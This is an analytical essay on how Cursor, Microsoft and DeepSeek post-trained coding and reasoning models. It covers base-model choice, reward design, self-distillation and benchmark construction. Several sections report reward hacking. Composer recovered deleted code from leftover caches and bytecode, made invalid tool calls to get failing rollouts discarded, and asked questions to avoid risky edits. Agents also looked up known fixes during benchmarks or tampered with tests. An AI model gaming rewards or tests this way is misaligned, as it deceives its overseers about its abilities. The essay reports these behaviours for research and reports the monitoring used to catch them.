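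Some of the gain probably came from learning to work in Cursor's harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, while Cursor measured 65.1 in its own harness. Composer 2 scored 73.7, which is 8.6 points above Cursor's figure for Kimi but only 0.7 above Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 leads Moonshot's figure by 11 points, so familiarity with the harness can't explain the whole gain. The source of the gain hardly matters to Cursor's customers, because they use the model in that harness.

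Cursor chose the base using three of its own tests. The first measured knowledge of programming facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. The second tested whether a model could reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. The third measured loss on Cursor's private code, which should not have been in any outside developer's training data.

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code, millions (lower is better) |
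|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |

DeepSeek V3.2 was better on two of the three, including loss, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The researchers deliberately ignored scores on agent benchmarks, since reinforcement learning can change those drastically. GLM-5 would have won on that basis, with 42.7 on CursorBench. (A model that scores 36 or 42.7 as a coding agent has presumably had some post-training, so these are not base models in the strict sense.)

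### Does a lower loss lead to a better agent?

Cursor did most of its continued pretraining on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens and finished with SFT on selected coding tasks. Loss on the company's codebase fell linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training.

To check that continued pretraining would help later in reinforcement learning, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model from Alibaba. They gave it three amounts of continued pretraining, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each checkpoint then went through the same small round of SFT and the same reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints with lower loss after SFT reached higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

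This result agrees with what Shen and colleagues found in chess and mathematics, and extends it to coding agents. But Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* of better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent", which is a strong conclusion to draw from three checkpoints of one model. As in the mathematics experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest loss had also been trained on the most text, so the test can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more training text. Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 suggests that it doesn't treat loss as decisive when comparing models from different developers.

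The technical report also offers evidence on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. During Composer 2's run, both the average score and the best score in K attempts rose steadily on held-out problems and CursorBench tasks. The researchers infer that training widened the range of problems the model could solve.

That may be right, but best-of-K scores also rise when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The result does show that raising the average score doesn't have to reduce coverage. One likely reason is that Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink in a run that repeatedly used the same 2,000 problems.

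### Training inside the product

Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, which introduces an interview with Cursor's Federico Cassano, gives the reasons for training a specialised model. A network's weights have limited capacity, so using all of it for software engineering in Cursor should make the model both better at that work and cheaper to run. Cursor therefore makes the training setup as similar to the product as it can.

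Each rollout starts with a codebase on its own virtual machine, hosted on the same platform that runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers. The machine can hold a full development environment, including a browser. Training uses the tools and message formats of the deployed editor. Some tools need outside services, so Cursor runs a second copy of its production backend for training. Demand for virtual machines comes in bursts, and each cluster can start more than 500 a second.

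Semantic search shows why this might be worth the expense. The tool finds code by its meaning instead of its exact wording, and a model has to learn when to use it and what to do with the results. Robinson reported that it improved Composer's score on questions about codebases by 23.5% in relative terms, and that Composer benefited particularly strongly compared with other models. He attributed this to practice with the same tool during training. The test did not directly measure how well Composer writes code.

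In some training environments, Cursor removes one of the product's tools or rejects slightly malformed tool calls that the real editor would accept, which trains the model to be more precise.

A rollout can be longer than the model's context, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Whenever the model runs out of context, it writes a summary and continues from that. All the text in the rollout, including the summaries, receives the final reward. A summary that leaves out something important tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely.

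The reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor adds smaller rewards and penalties for communication, coding style and habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor sometimes had to add more during the run, such as when the model began writing long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal.

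Another penalty discourages unnecessary effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of x add 2.0 to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to be quick on easy requests but only weakly to cut difficult ones short. Cursor found that it also encouraged the model to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls at once.

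Standard GRPO can exaggerate small rewards like these because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts all solve a task but one loses 0.02 for style, that rollout's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed the task and the other three had succeeded. Cursor leaves out the division, so the advantage is −0.015 for the style fault and −0.75 for the failure, which keeps the style fault's effect on the update small.

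The run also depended on numerical details. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights can send the same token to different sub-networks. Cursor records which sub-networks the model used during generation and makes the training software use them too, except for a few implausible choices. In one low-precision number format, replacing exact division with a faster approximation made training collapse after roughly a hundred steps.

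### Feature deletion and the shortcuts it left open

As Composer improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder tasks. Cursor had already shifted Composer 2's training towards tasks that took many turns or a lot of reasoning. For Composer 2.5, it selected and created harder tasks throughout the run.

One method, feature deletion, turns existing software into new problems:

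1. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests.
2. It removes a feature that the tests cover, deleting code and files but leaving the rest of the program working.
3. Composer gets the reduced codebase and has to build the feature again.
4. The original tests check the result and provide the reward.

The method produces a task that is known to be solvable, and a checker for it, without a person writing either. The codebase is also a real one and has the size and messiness of one.

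However, deleting a feature doesn't always remove every trace of it. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a cache left behind by a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and the inputs it expects). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both cases with AI agents that monitor training.

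Both shortcuts count as reward hacking, even though neither broke the tests and a resourceful engineer might do the same. The task was meant to teach the model to design and write the missing code, and rewarding it for recovering the answer teaches it to look for leftover traces of that code instead. Cursor gives no figure for how often this happened, so it is hard to say how much of the training it affected.

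### Hints for individual mistakes

Giving every token in a rollout the same reward becomes a bigger problem when the rollout contains hundreds of tool calls. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist but still finishes the task, the bad call gets the same reward as the useful ones.

Cursor's remedy in Composer 2.5 uses on-policy distillation, with the model as its own teacher. For the turn that went wrong, the system inserts a short hint into the text, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and compares the model's token probabilities with and without it. For example, the model might give an unavailable tool a 60% probability without the hint and 5% with it. An additional loss moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This loss applies only to that turn, while the usual reward still covers the whole rollout.

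After enough examples, the model should behave as if it had read the reminder even when there is none. Cursor used the technique for tool errors, coding style and communication. It can work only where a hint improves the model's behaviour, so it seems better suited to removing bad habits than to teaching the model to solve problems it currently can't. Cursor published no comparison with and without the hints, so their share of Composer 2.5's 11-point gain is unknown.

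### Learning from people who use the product

A programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so Cursor also trains Composer on real use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It updates the weights, checks the new checkpoint on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

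The speed keeps the data close to on-policy. User reactions are a noisy signal, and each update needs a very large batch. Older data would also risk pushing a behaviour past the point where people like it.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
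| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay before the user gets a result | −10.3% |

An A/B test isolates the effect of an update far better than a comparison between successive releases. But the quality improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The measures also reflect everyday satisfaction more than the ability to solve difficult problems.

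Training on real use led to new reward hacks. Cursor at first discarded any rollout with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded rollouts brought no penalty. Cursor now counts these rollouts as negative examples. Other pipelines, including INTELLECT-3's, discard rollouts when the testing system breaks down, and this case shows why the model must not be able to cause the breakdown.

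The other hack was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a bad edit could lower it, and Composer could avoid that risk by asking a clarifying question. It started asking questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because people who need working code will notice. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Their own examples show how easily that condition fails. The reward had been favouring the drop in editing that monitoring revealed.

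### How Cursor builds its benchmark

CursorBench tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, so each task has a realistic prompt and a known solution. AI agents grade the answers. Jain's team replaces the tasks every few months as people start to use agents for larger jobs.

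The prompts are short and often vague. One consists of an error trace and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. The median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with seven to ten on SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. In one task, an engineer reports that a program fails even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to trace the failure through production logs, which also contain irrelevant warnings, to a bug in the tool that converts the code.

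Cursor objects to public benchmarks for several reasons. They concentrate on isolated bug fixes or puzzles, such as finding the best move in a chess position. Their prompts specify details that a real request would leave open, or their tests reject valid alternative solutions. They measure only whether code works, though developers also care about its readability, cost and speed. Their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had faulty tests.

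Cursor's best evidence concerns agents looking up answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at problems from SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. Jain then repeated the tests with each project's history hidden and almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop of any model in the study.

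Blocking the internet also prevents honest uses such as reading documentation, so the drop may slightly overstate the cheating. Even so, the drop casts doubt on Composer 2.5's public scores. Its SWE-bench Multilingual score fell 7.5 points under the stricter conditions, more than the 6.1 points it had gained over Composer 2. The study has no score for Composer 2 under those conditions, and that model may have looked up answers too, so the real gain could be anywhere from nothing to more than 6.1 points. Training on deleted features may even have made Composer 2.5 better at finding old code, but nobody has tested that.

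### The developer owns the test

Private tasks avoid most of these problems, but outsiders can't inspect or repeat the test. Cursor writes the tasks, runs the graders, sells one of the models tested and uses the scores to guide that model's training. It also trains Composer in the same harness it uses for the test, while competing models are not trained there. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results alongside other benchmarks, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check.

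Contamination is possible even with private code. The technical report describes CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination". Four months later, Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left CursorBench out of the announced results and removed the data for later models.

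However, Cursor doesn't present its models as the best. GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on version 3.0, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 72.9% on version 3.1. Composer 2.5's main advantage was its price. It scored 63.2% at an average of $0.55 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting scored 64.8% at $11.02.

Some outside evidence also supports the improvement. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 at 62 on its index of coding agents, close to Opus 4.7 at 66 and GPT-5.5 at 65. On a set of hard SWE-bench Pro problems, the score rose from 12% to 47%. This second result needs caution because Composer 2.5 lost 21 points on SWE-bench Pro when Jain blocked access to the answers.

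Composer 2.5 lost its earlier ranking in version 4.0 of CursorBench, to which Cursor added longer tasks, such as investigations and managing running jobs. Cursor reported a score of 27.7% for Composer 2.5 and 57.8% for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the other models on that list are newer than Composer 2.5. Its score fell from 63.2% because the test became harder, not because the model changed, so a CursorBench score is hard to interpret without its version number.

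### From Composer to Grok

Cursor had not released Composer 3 by late November 2026. In *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a thread on the company's forum, a staff member wrote that Cursor still supported Composer 2.5 and still planned new models of that size.

The larger models are now called Grok. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July, on a broader mix of data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor. Engineers specified each training problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environments. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November, the editor had become Grok Build, though it kept its agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

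Grok 4.7, like Composer 2, combined a new base model with more reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model than Grok 4.6's and a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours. At the same effort setting, the score on CursorBench 4.0 rose from 41.4% to 46.3%. As with Composer 2, the published results don't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

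## MAI-Thinking-1: a development process built for repeated improvement

Cursor's results don't show outsiders how much each change to Composer contributed, but Microsoft has given much more detail about how it weighed changes to its first in-house reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, presents the model as the first product of a "hill-climbing machine", the company's term for the data pipelines, training software, environments, rewards and tests that it can keep improving and rerun. The announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), puts this process ahead of the model.

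MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts network with about one trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, and mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion.

### How much an architecture change is worth

The engineers try out each new design on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. The full ladder runs from 12 layers, with 365 million parameters in use per token, to 78 layers, with 35.6 billion. All models in a ladder train on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The engineers first fit a curve to the results of the existing design:

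L = A · C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, while A and α set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. If a candidate design reaches loss L′ with compute C′, the engineers solve the formula for the compute the old design would need to reach L′, and divide:

efficiency gain = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

This is a compute-equivalent gain for a change of architecture. As with Olmo Hybrid, small differences in loss can correspond to large gains. If α is 0.1 and the gap between the candidate's loss and the floor is 4% smaller than the old design's at the same compute, the gain is 1.5.

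The loss is a weighted average over nearly 40 private sets of text. Code counts for half, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. A design that mainly improves general knowledge would therefore reduce the loss only slightly.

The engineers can also measure C in training time, which sometimes reverses the result. One candidate used mixture-of-experts layers throughout instead of alternating them with ordinary layers, as the existing design does. Its gain was 1.03 with C measured in arithmetic operations but only 0.82 with C measured in training time on Microsoft's existing software, and the team kept the alternating layout.

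From the second version of the architecture to the fifth, the gain in operations reached about 1.7:

| Version | Main change | Active parameters | Efficiency gain | Hardware utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | First version on new GPUs | 23B | 1.00 | 22% |
| v3 | No limit on how many tokens one sub-network can take | 23B | 1.40 | 22% |
| v4 | 512 sub-networks instead of 192, eight per token instead of four | 23B | 1.69 | 20% |
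| v5 | Larger model | 35B | 1.69 | 20% |

The final design thus needed about 59% of the compute that v2 would have needed to reach the same loss. Changes other than those listed also contributed to this gain. Hardware utilisation fell slightly, so the saving in GPU time was smaller, a factor of about 1.5.

The figure also covers only the loss before post-training. Microsoft has published no experiment comparing the old and new architectures after the same reinforcement learning, and Olmo Hybrid's early lead in mathematics became a deficit during post-training. The engineers did consider later stages in at least one pretraining decision, letting the learning rate fall to a tenth of its peak instead of the more common hundredth because this gave better results after reinforcement learning.

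Small-scale tests can also mislead. For an earlier generation, the team compared a data mix heavy in code with one heavy in science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mix gave lower loss on scientific text, as expected. In models with 23 billion active parameters, the code-heavy mix overtook it about halfway through a run of 20 trillion tokens. The team suspects the cause was two scientific sources that contained many near-duplicates and made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix but only 0.3% of the code-heavy one. These sources probably helped small models but had too little variety for large ones. The team then paid more attention to how a mix's advantage changed with scale.

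### Reinforcement learning without reasoning examples

Like R1-Zero, the model began reinforcement learning without any SFT on written-out reasoning, and the first run in science and mathematics used R1-Zero's prompt template. Microsoft had also added no text generated by language models to the pretraining data and had tried to filter such text out of web pages. This makes the run a cleaner test than R1-Zero, whose base model was trained on many answers by OpenAI's models. The test is still imperfect because such filters miss some generated text, and some of the web pages date from September 2025, a year after the release of o1.

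The algorithm is a modified GRPO, and much of the work went into choosing which problems to train on. The current model first makes 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed, it makes 128 more. The system trains on these 128 only if between 10% and 80% of them succeed.

The first check saves a lot of computation. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time, and the system drops the problem without generating the other 128. The second check is stricter than GRPO requires. If the solve rate is 5%, the problem passes the first check more often than not but has only about a 1% chance of passing the second. A group with six successes in 128 still provides a training signal, since GRPO would give each success an advantage of about +4.5.

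Microsoft AI discards such groups because it considers the signal too weak, but it reports no comparison of thresholds. As a result, the model rarely trains on problems it solves less than a tenth of the time, which leave the most room for new abilities. However, the solve rate always comes from the current model, so a problem that is too hard at first can enter training later, once practice on easier ones has raised its solve rate.

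### Keeping answers varied and letting them grow

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is the average of −log p, as in pretraining loss, but over the tokens the model writes itself. An entropy of 0 means the model is always certain, and Microsoft's target of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% for each token the model writes. Training becomes unstable if entropy grows out of control, but if it falls too low, the model's attempts at a problem become so similar that GRPO has little to compare.

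GRPO limits how much one batch can raise a token's probability, and Microsoft adjusts this limit to control entropy. A token in a successful rollout gets no further push once its probability reaches (2.5 + k) times its old value. This hardly affects common tokens, because a probability of 50% can't rise 2.5-fold, but it holds back rare ones. After each update, the system raises k by 0.25 if entropy is below the target and lowers it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 2.5. Raising k when answers become too uniform lets rare tokens in successful rollouts gain probability faster. The engineers found that this worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the training objective.

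Microsoft first limited each answer to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. It started low because a weak model seldom needs long reasoning, and generating text takes more compute than any other part of the process. In Microsoft's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 GPUs were used only to generate text.

A penalty also discouraged needless length, especially on easy problems:

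penalty = 0.25 · (solve rate) · (answer length / maximum length)

An answer that fills the token limit incurs a length penalty of 0.2 on a problem with an 80% solve rate but only 0.025 on one with a 10% solve rate. The penalty per token halves whenever the limit doubles, and the engineers removed it when the limit reached 128,000 tokens. As with R1-Zero, some of the final gain therefore came from letting the model write more.

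### Three specialists and one final model

The team trained three specialist models in parallel, using the same basic method with different tasks and rewards.

The STEM specialist had the longest run. Its dataset held more than five million problems, many extracted from textbooks and academic PDFs, along with 160,000 programming problems with tests. The team rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open-answer questions, because a lucky guess would otherwise earn a reward. It also looked for wrong answer keys. When a strong model rarely reached the official answer, a judge compared that answer with the model's most common one without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's, the team dropped the problem.

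Microsoft trained the agentic specialist on software engineering and other tool use. For the software engineering tasks, it started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub. About 4.87 million met its basic criteria and were linked to a description of the problem. An AI agent tried to build a working environment for each, and 265,617 passed every check. The team wrote new problems and tests for many of the rejected environments that ran properly but had poor task descriptions.

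Models cheated in these environments by searching the web for the original fix, looking for it in the project's saved history, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It still needed language models to monitor the rollouts, because an agent can also interfere with the software that runs the tests.

The agentic run also included STEM problems, which made training more stable and improved performance on software and tool tasks. The agentic tasks did not affect STEM performance.

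For the helpfulness and safety specialist, the team scored responses with a reward model, AI judges and rules that a program could check. Adding the scores together would have let good writing make up for unsafe content. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policy still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. The team therefore gave the minimum reward to any response that the safety judge marked as a violation.

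The team merged the three specialists by fine-tuning one model on rollouts from all of them, whereas DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation for this step. STEM and contest programming supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because those examples contain long reasoning. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples and only 2% of the tokens, which apparently didn't harm those abilities. A short final reinforcement learning run then improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. This run had to include some STEM and programming problems, because reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse without them.

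### Scores before and after

Microsoft shows its runs' starting scores only as points on charts. The AIME 2025 chart in the announcement has an axis from 20% to 100%, which suggests the STEM run began above 20%. The finished model scored 97.0%, so the total gain may be around 70 points. It also scored 94.5% on AIME 2026, an exam newer than the web pages, PDFs and code in its pretraining data, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the result.

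The finished model's scores are below, with figures for the other models from their own developers:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | 96.4 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
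| SWE-bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

The weakest result is on Terminal-Bench, and Microsoft's software tasks included no environments designed for that kind of terminal work. General command-line practice evidently transferred only partly to the benchmark.

Microsoft's base model had lower pretraining loss than Kimi K2's base model on all four sets of private text that Microsoft AI used for the comparison. Yet Kimi K2.6, a later model in the Kimi series, scored higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on every benchmark for which both have results. Moonshot AI may have improved the pretraining in between, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with Cursor's decision not to choose a base model by loss alone.

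### Carrying progress forward by self-distillation

A long reinforcement learning run can collapse, or a better base model may become available before the run ends. Starting over would waste the training already done, so Microsoft uses self-distillation. Its engineers save the rollouts from a run, fine-tune a mid-trained checkpoint on a selection of them, and continue reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

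After a collapse, returning to an earlier checkpoint often doesn't help, because small numerical errors may have damaged the weights many steps before the scores dropped. The rollouts are only text, so training on them can pass on what the model had learned without the damaged weights. The same procedure moves progress to a new base model and lets the engineers remove rollouts with reward hacking or change the format. They used it to move the STEM run from R1-Zero's template to Microsoft's chat format.

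Llama 3 and R1 had also restarted from pretrained weights. Microsoft restarted repeatedly during its STEM run and tested which rollouts worked best:

- About a million rollouts were enough to match the earlier model. Much larger sets added little and risked making the answers so uniform that later reinforcement learning had less to explore.
- Rollouts from late in the run worked best. Including very early ones lowered performance noticeably, and the model needed many further steps to recover.
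- Rollouts from several strong checkpoints were better than rollouts from the last one alone, which led to weaker results after reinforcement learning resumed. The team thinks the mixture is more varied.
- For the same number of tokens, it was better to cover more problems than to include more solutions to each.
- Choosing rollouts at random beat choosing the shortest, as well as several other selection rules.
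- Including rollouts with wrong final answers made little difference. The team had more than enough correct ones and used only those.

When the rollouts came from a stage with a short length limit, the model could lose its ability to handle long texts. The engineers prevented this by mixing in mid-training data.

Microsoft AI gives no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the differences is unclear. Self-distillation also makes the AIME 2025 result harder to interpret. During the STEM run, the team switched to newer base models, raised the length limit and improved the algorithm. Some of the rise to 97.0% therefore came from better pretraining, whereas R1-Zero's gain came entirely from training on one set of pretrained weights.

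The method is also in slight tension with Microsoft's principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company avoids training on other developers' models because it believes a model that imitates another is tied to its teacher's design and adapts poorly to new situations. It has published no experiment that tests this. Its own models repeatedly imitated earlier versions and then kept improving, so imitation by itself doesn't seem to prevent further progress.

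### Recovering a run from its rollouts

If a million rollouts can transfer a run's progress to another model, the gain must exist in the data as well as in the weights. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea further in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics for 1,000 steps using MaxRL, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but gives more weight to hard problems, and saved the 4,096 rollouts from each step. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the saved batches in order, with one update per batch. The batches included both right and wrong answers, with no rewards or anything else to distinguish them.

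The copy followed the original run closely throughout. The average differences in pass@k were 0.2 to 1.1 points across three mathematics and science benchmarks and, in a separate run, Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Copies of GRPO runs and of a run with a 4B model also ended up close to the originals.

A model can imitate wrong answers along with correct ones and still match the accuracy of the model that wrote them. Suppose the base model solves 57% of a set of problems and a later checkpoint solves 70%. About 70% of the later checkpoint's answers are correct, so a model that learns to imitate all of them will also be right about 70% of the time. The rewards had already changed which answers the original model wrote.

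Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved rollouts, rewards included, worked far worse. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues explain this by showing that, for each problem, the repeated update tries to increase

w · p · [ −KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂) ]

Here π is the model that generated the rollouts, π⁺ is the distribution of its correct answers, π̂ is the copy, p is the solve rate, and w is a weight that depends on the algorithm. The first term pulls the copy towards correct answers, and the second rewards it for being different from π. In the original run the two models are the same, so the second term has no effect. Once the copy has drifted even slightly, the term pushes it further away with each update. Fine-tuning reduces KL(π ‖ π̂), which pulls the copy back towards π.

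The order of the batches mattered. When the researchers replayed them in reverse, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest rollouts. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that early rollouts are harmful.

It also suggests that most of the archive is unnecessary for recovering the final model. The researchers fine-tuned the base model repeatedly on the last batch alone, which contains 0.1% of the rollouts. The table shows how far each model's pass@k was from that of the original run's final model, in points averaged over several values of k:

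| Model and benchmark | Base model | Copy from all batches | Copy from the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The result is most impressive on the logic puzzles, where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 2.1% to 69.7% and the last batch recovered nearly all of that gain. The MATH-500 result is less telling because much of the gain didn't require practice in mathematics. The model trained only on logic puzzles also improved there, from 57.4% to 67.4%, compared with 70.8% for the model trained on mathematics. With just 16 rollouts from the last batch, a copy came within 3.3 points of the accuracy it reached with all 4,096, which fits Lambert's argument for elicitation.

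One batch isn't always enough. SmolLM2, a much smaller model, needed the last 50 batches to come within a point of the original. In a maze task, the original run reached 25.2%, while a copy reached 15.7% using only the last batch and 24.7% using the last ten.

The saving is also smaller than it looks, because producing the last batch required the 999 steps before it. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of answers, and that learning from those answers is comparatively easy. This may help explain why distillation was so effective in DeepSeek's experiments.

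Saved rollouts can combine specialists too. The researchers fine-tuned one base model on the last batches from the mathematics and puzzle runs, alternating between them, and compared it with three ways of merging the specialists' weights:

| Model | Mathematics, six benchmarks | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 46.4 | 3.4 |
| Puzzle specialist | 43.5 | 69.7 |
| Average of the two models' weights | 45.4 | 30.2 |
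| Task arithmetic, which adds together each specialist's changes to the weights | 45.5 | 54.3 |
| TIES, a more selective way to merge weights | 46.1 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning on both last batches | 46.4 | 68.3 |

This supports Microsoft's choice to merge its specialists through their rollouts, although these models are hundreds of times smaller than MAI-Thinking-1 and there were only two of them.

The two projects seem to disagree about whether rollouts from the end of a run are enough. Microsoft got weaker results from the final checkpoint's rollouts alone, while the last batch was nearly enough for the Qwen models. But Microsoft judged its copies after more reinforcement learning, and Sheng and colleagues scored theirs straight after fine-tuning. A copy can match the original's score and still be a worse starting point for the next run if its answers are less varied.

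## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: gains from tasks and environments without a new algorithm

Microsoft AI switched base models and improved its algorithm during the same STEM run, so its results don't show which change mattered most. For V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, DeepSeek kept the previous generation's post-training recipe nearly unchanged and worked almost entirely on the tasks. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains".

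The gains are largest on agent tasks. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 54.4% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor to the command-line benchmark that Cursor used, the score rose from 7.6% to 30.0%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the inherited recipe, which trains a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and then GRPO, and merges the specialists by on-policy distillation. When no program can check an answer, the model being trained also acts as the judge, scoring attempts against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

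### A model that writes tasks

DeepSeek divides every task into a problem, an environment and a verification system. In a coding task, these might be a request for a new feature, a container with the project and its tools, and tests to check whether the feature works. The parts have to be consistent with each other. If a test calls a function by a name that isn't in the request, good solutions will fail.

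DeepSeek trains its own model to write such tasks and rewards it for difficulty, meaning that the task isn't trivial, and correctness, meaning that no part has a critical flaw. If the model were rewarded only for difficulty, it could write tasks with broken tests, since every attempt would fail them just as it would fail a very hard problem. With only the correctness reward, it could write tasks that every attempt solves, and GRPO would have no differences in score to learn from. DeepSeek doesn't publish formulas for the two rewards or figures for how much the training improved the tasks.

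DeepSeek continues to audit each task after it enters use, with the new rollouts from every reinforcement learning run. A stronger model may find a loophole in a task that looked sound when weaker models attempted it.

### How agents build a coding task

The raw material comes from two places. One is coding sessions that DeepSeek's employees and outside partners share, from which the pipeline keeps complex tasks and those the model handled badly. The other is public GitHub projects with enough stars. Several agents then divide the work:

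1. A planning agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can verify changes to it. It picks a starting point, designs several substantial changes and lists what the tests should check. Some checks must fail before the change and pass afterwards. Others must pass both times, which catches solutions that break something else.
2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and tries everything out. It also removes traces that would give away the solution.
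3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent reads the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, for checks that don't match the description and for opportunities to cheat.
5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts any checks that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through verification again.

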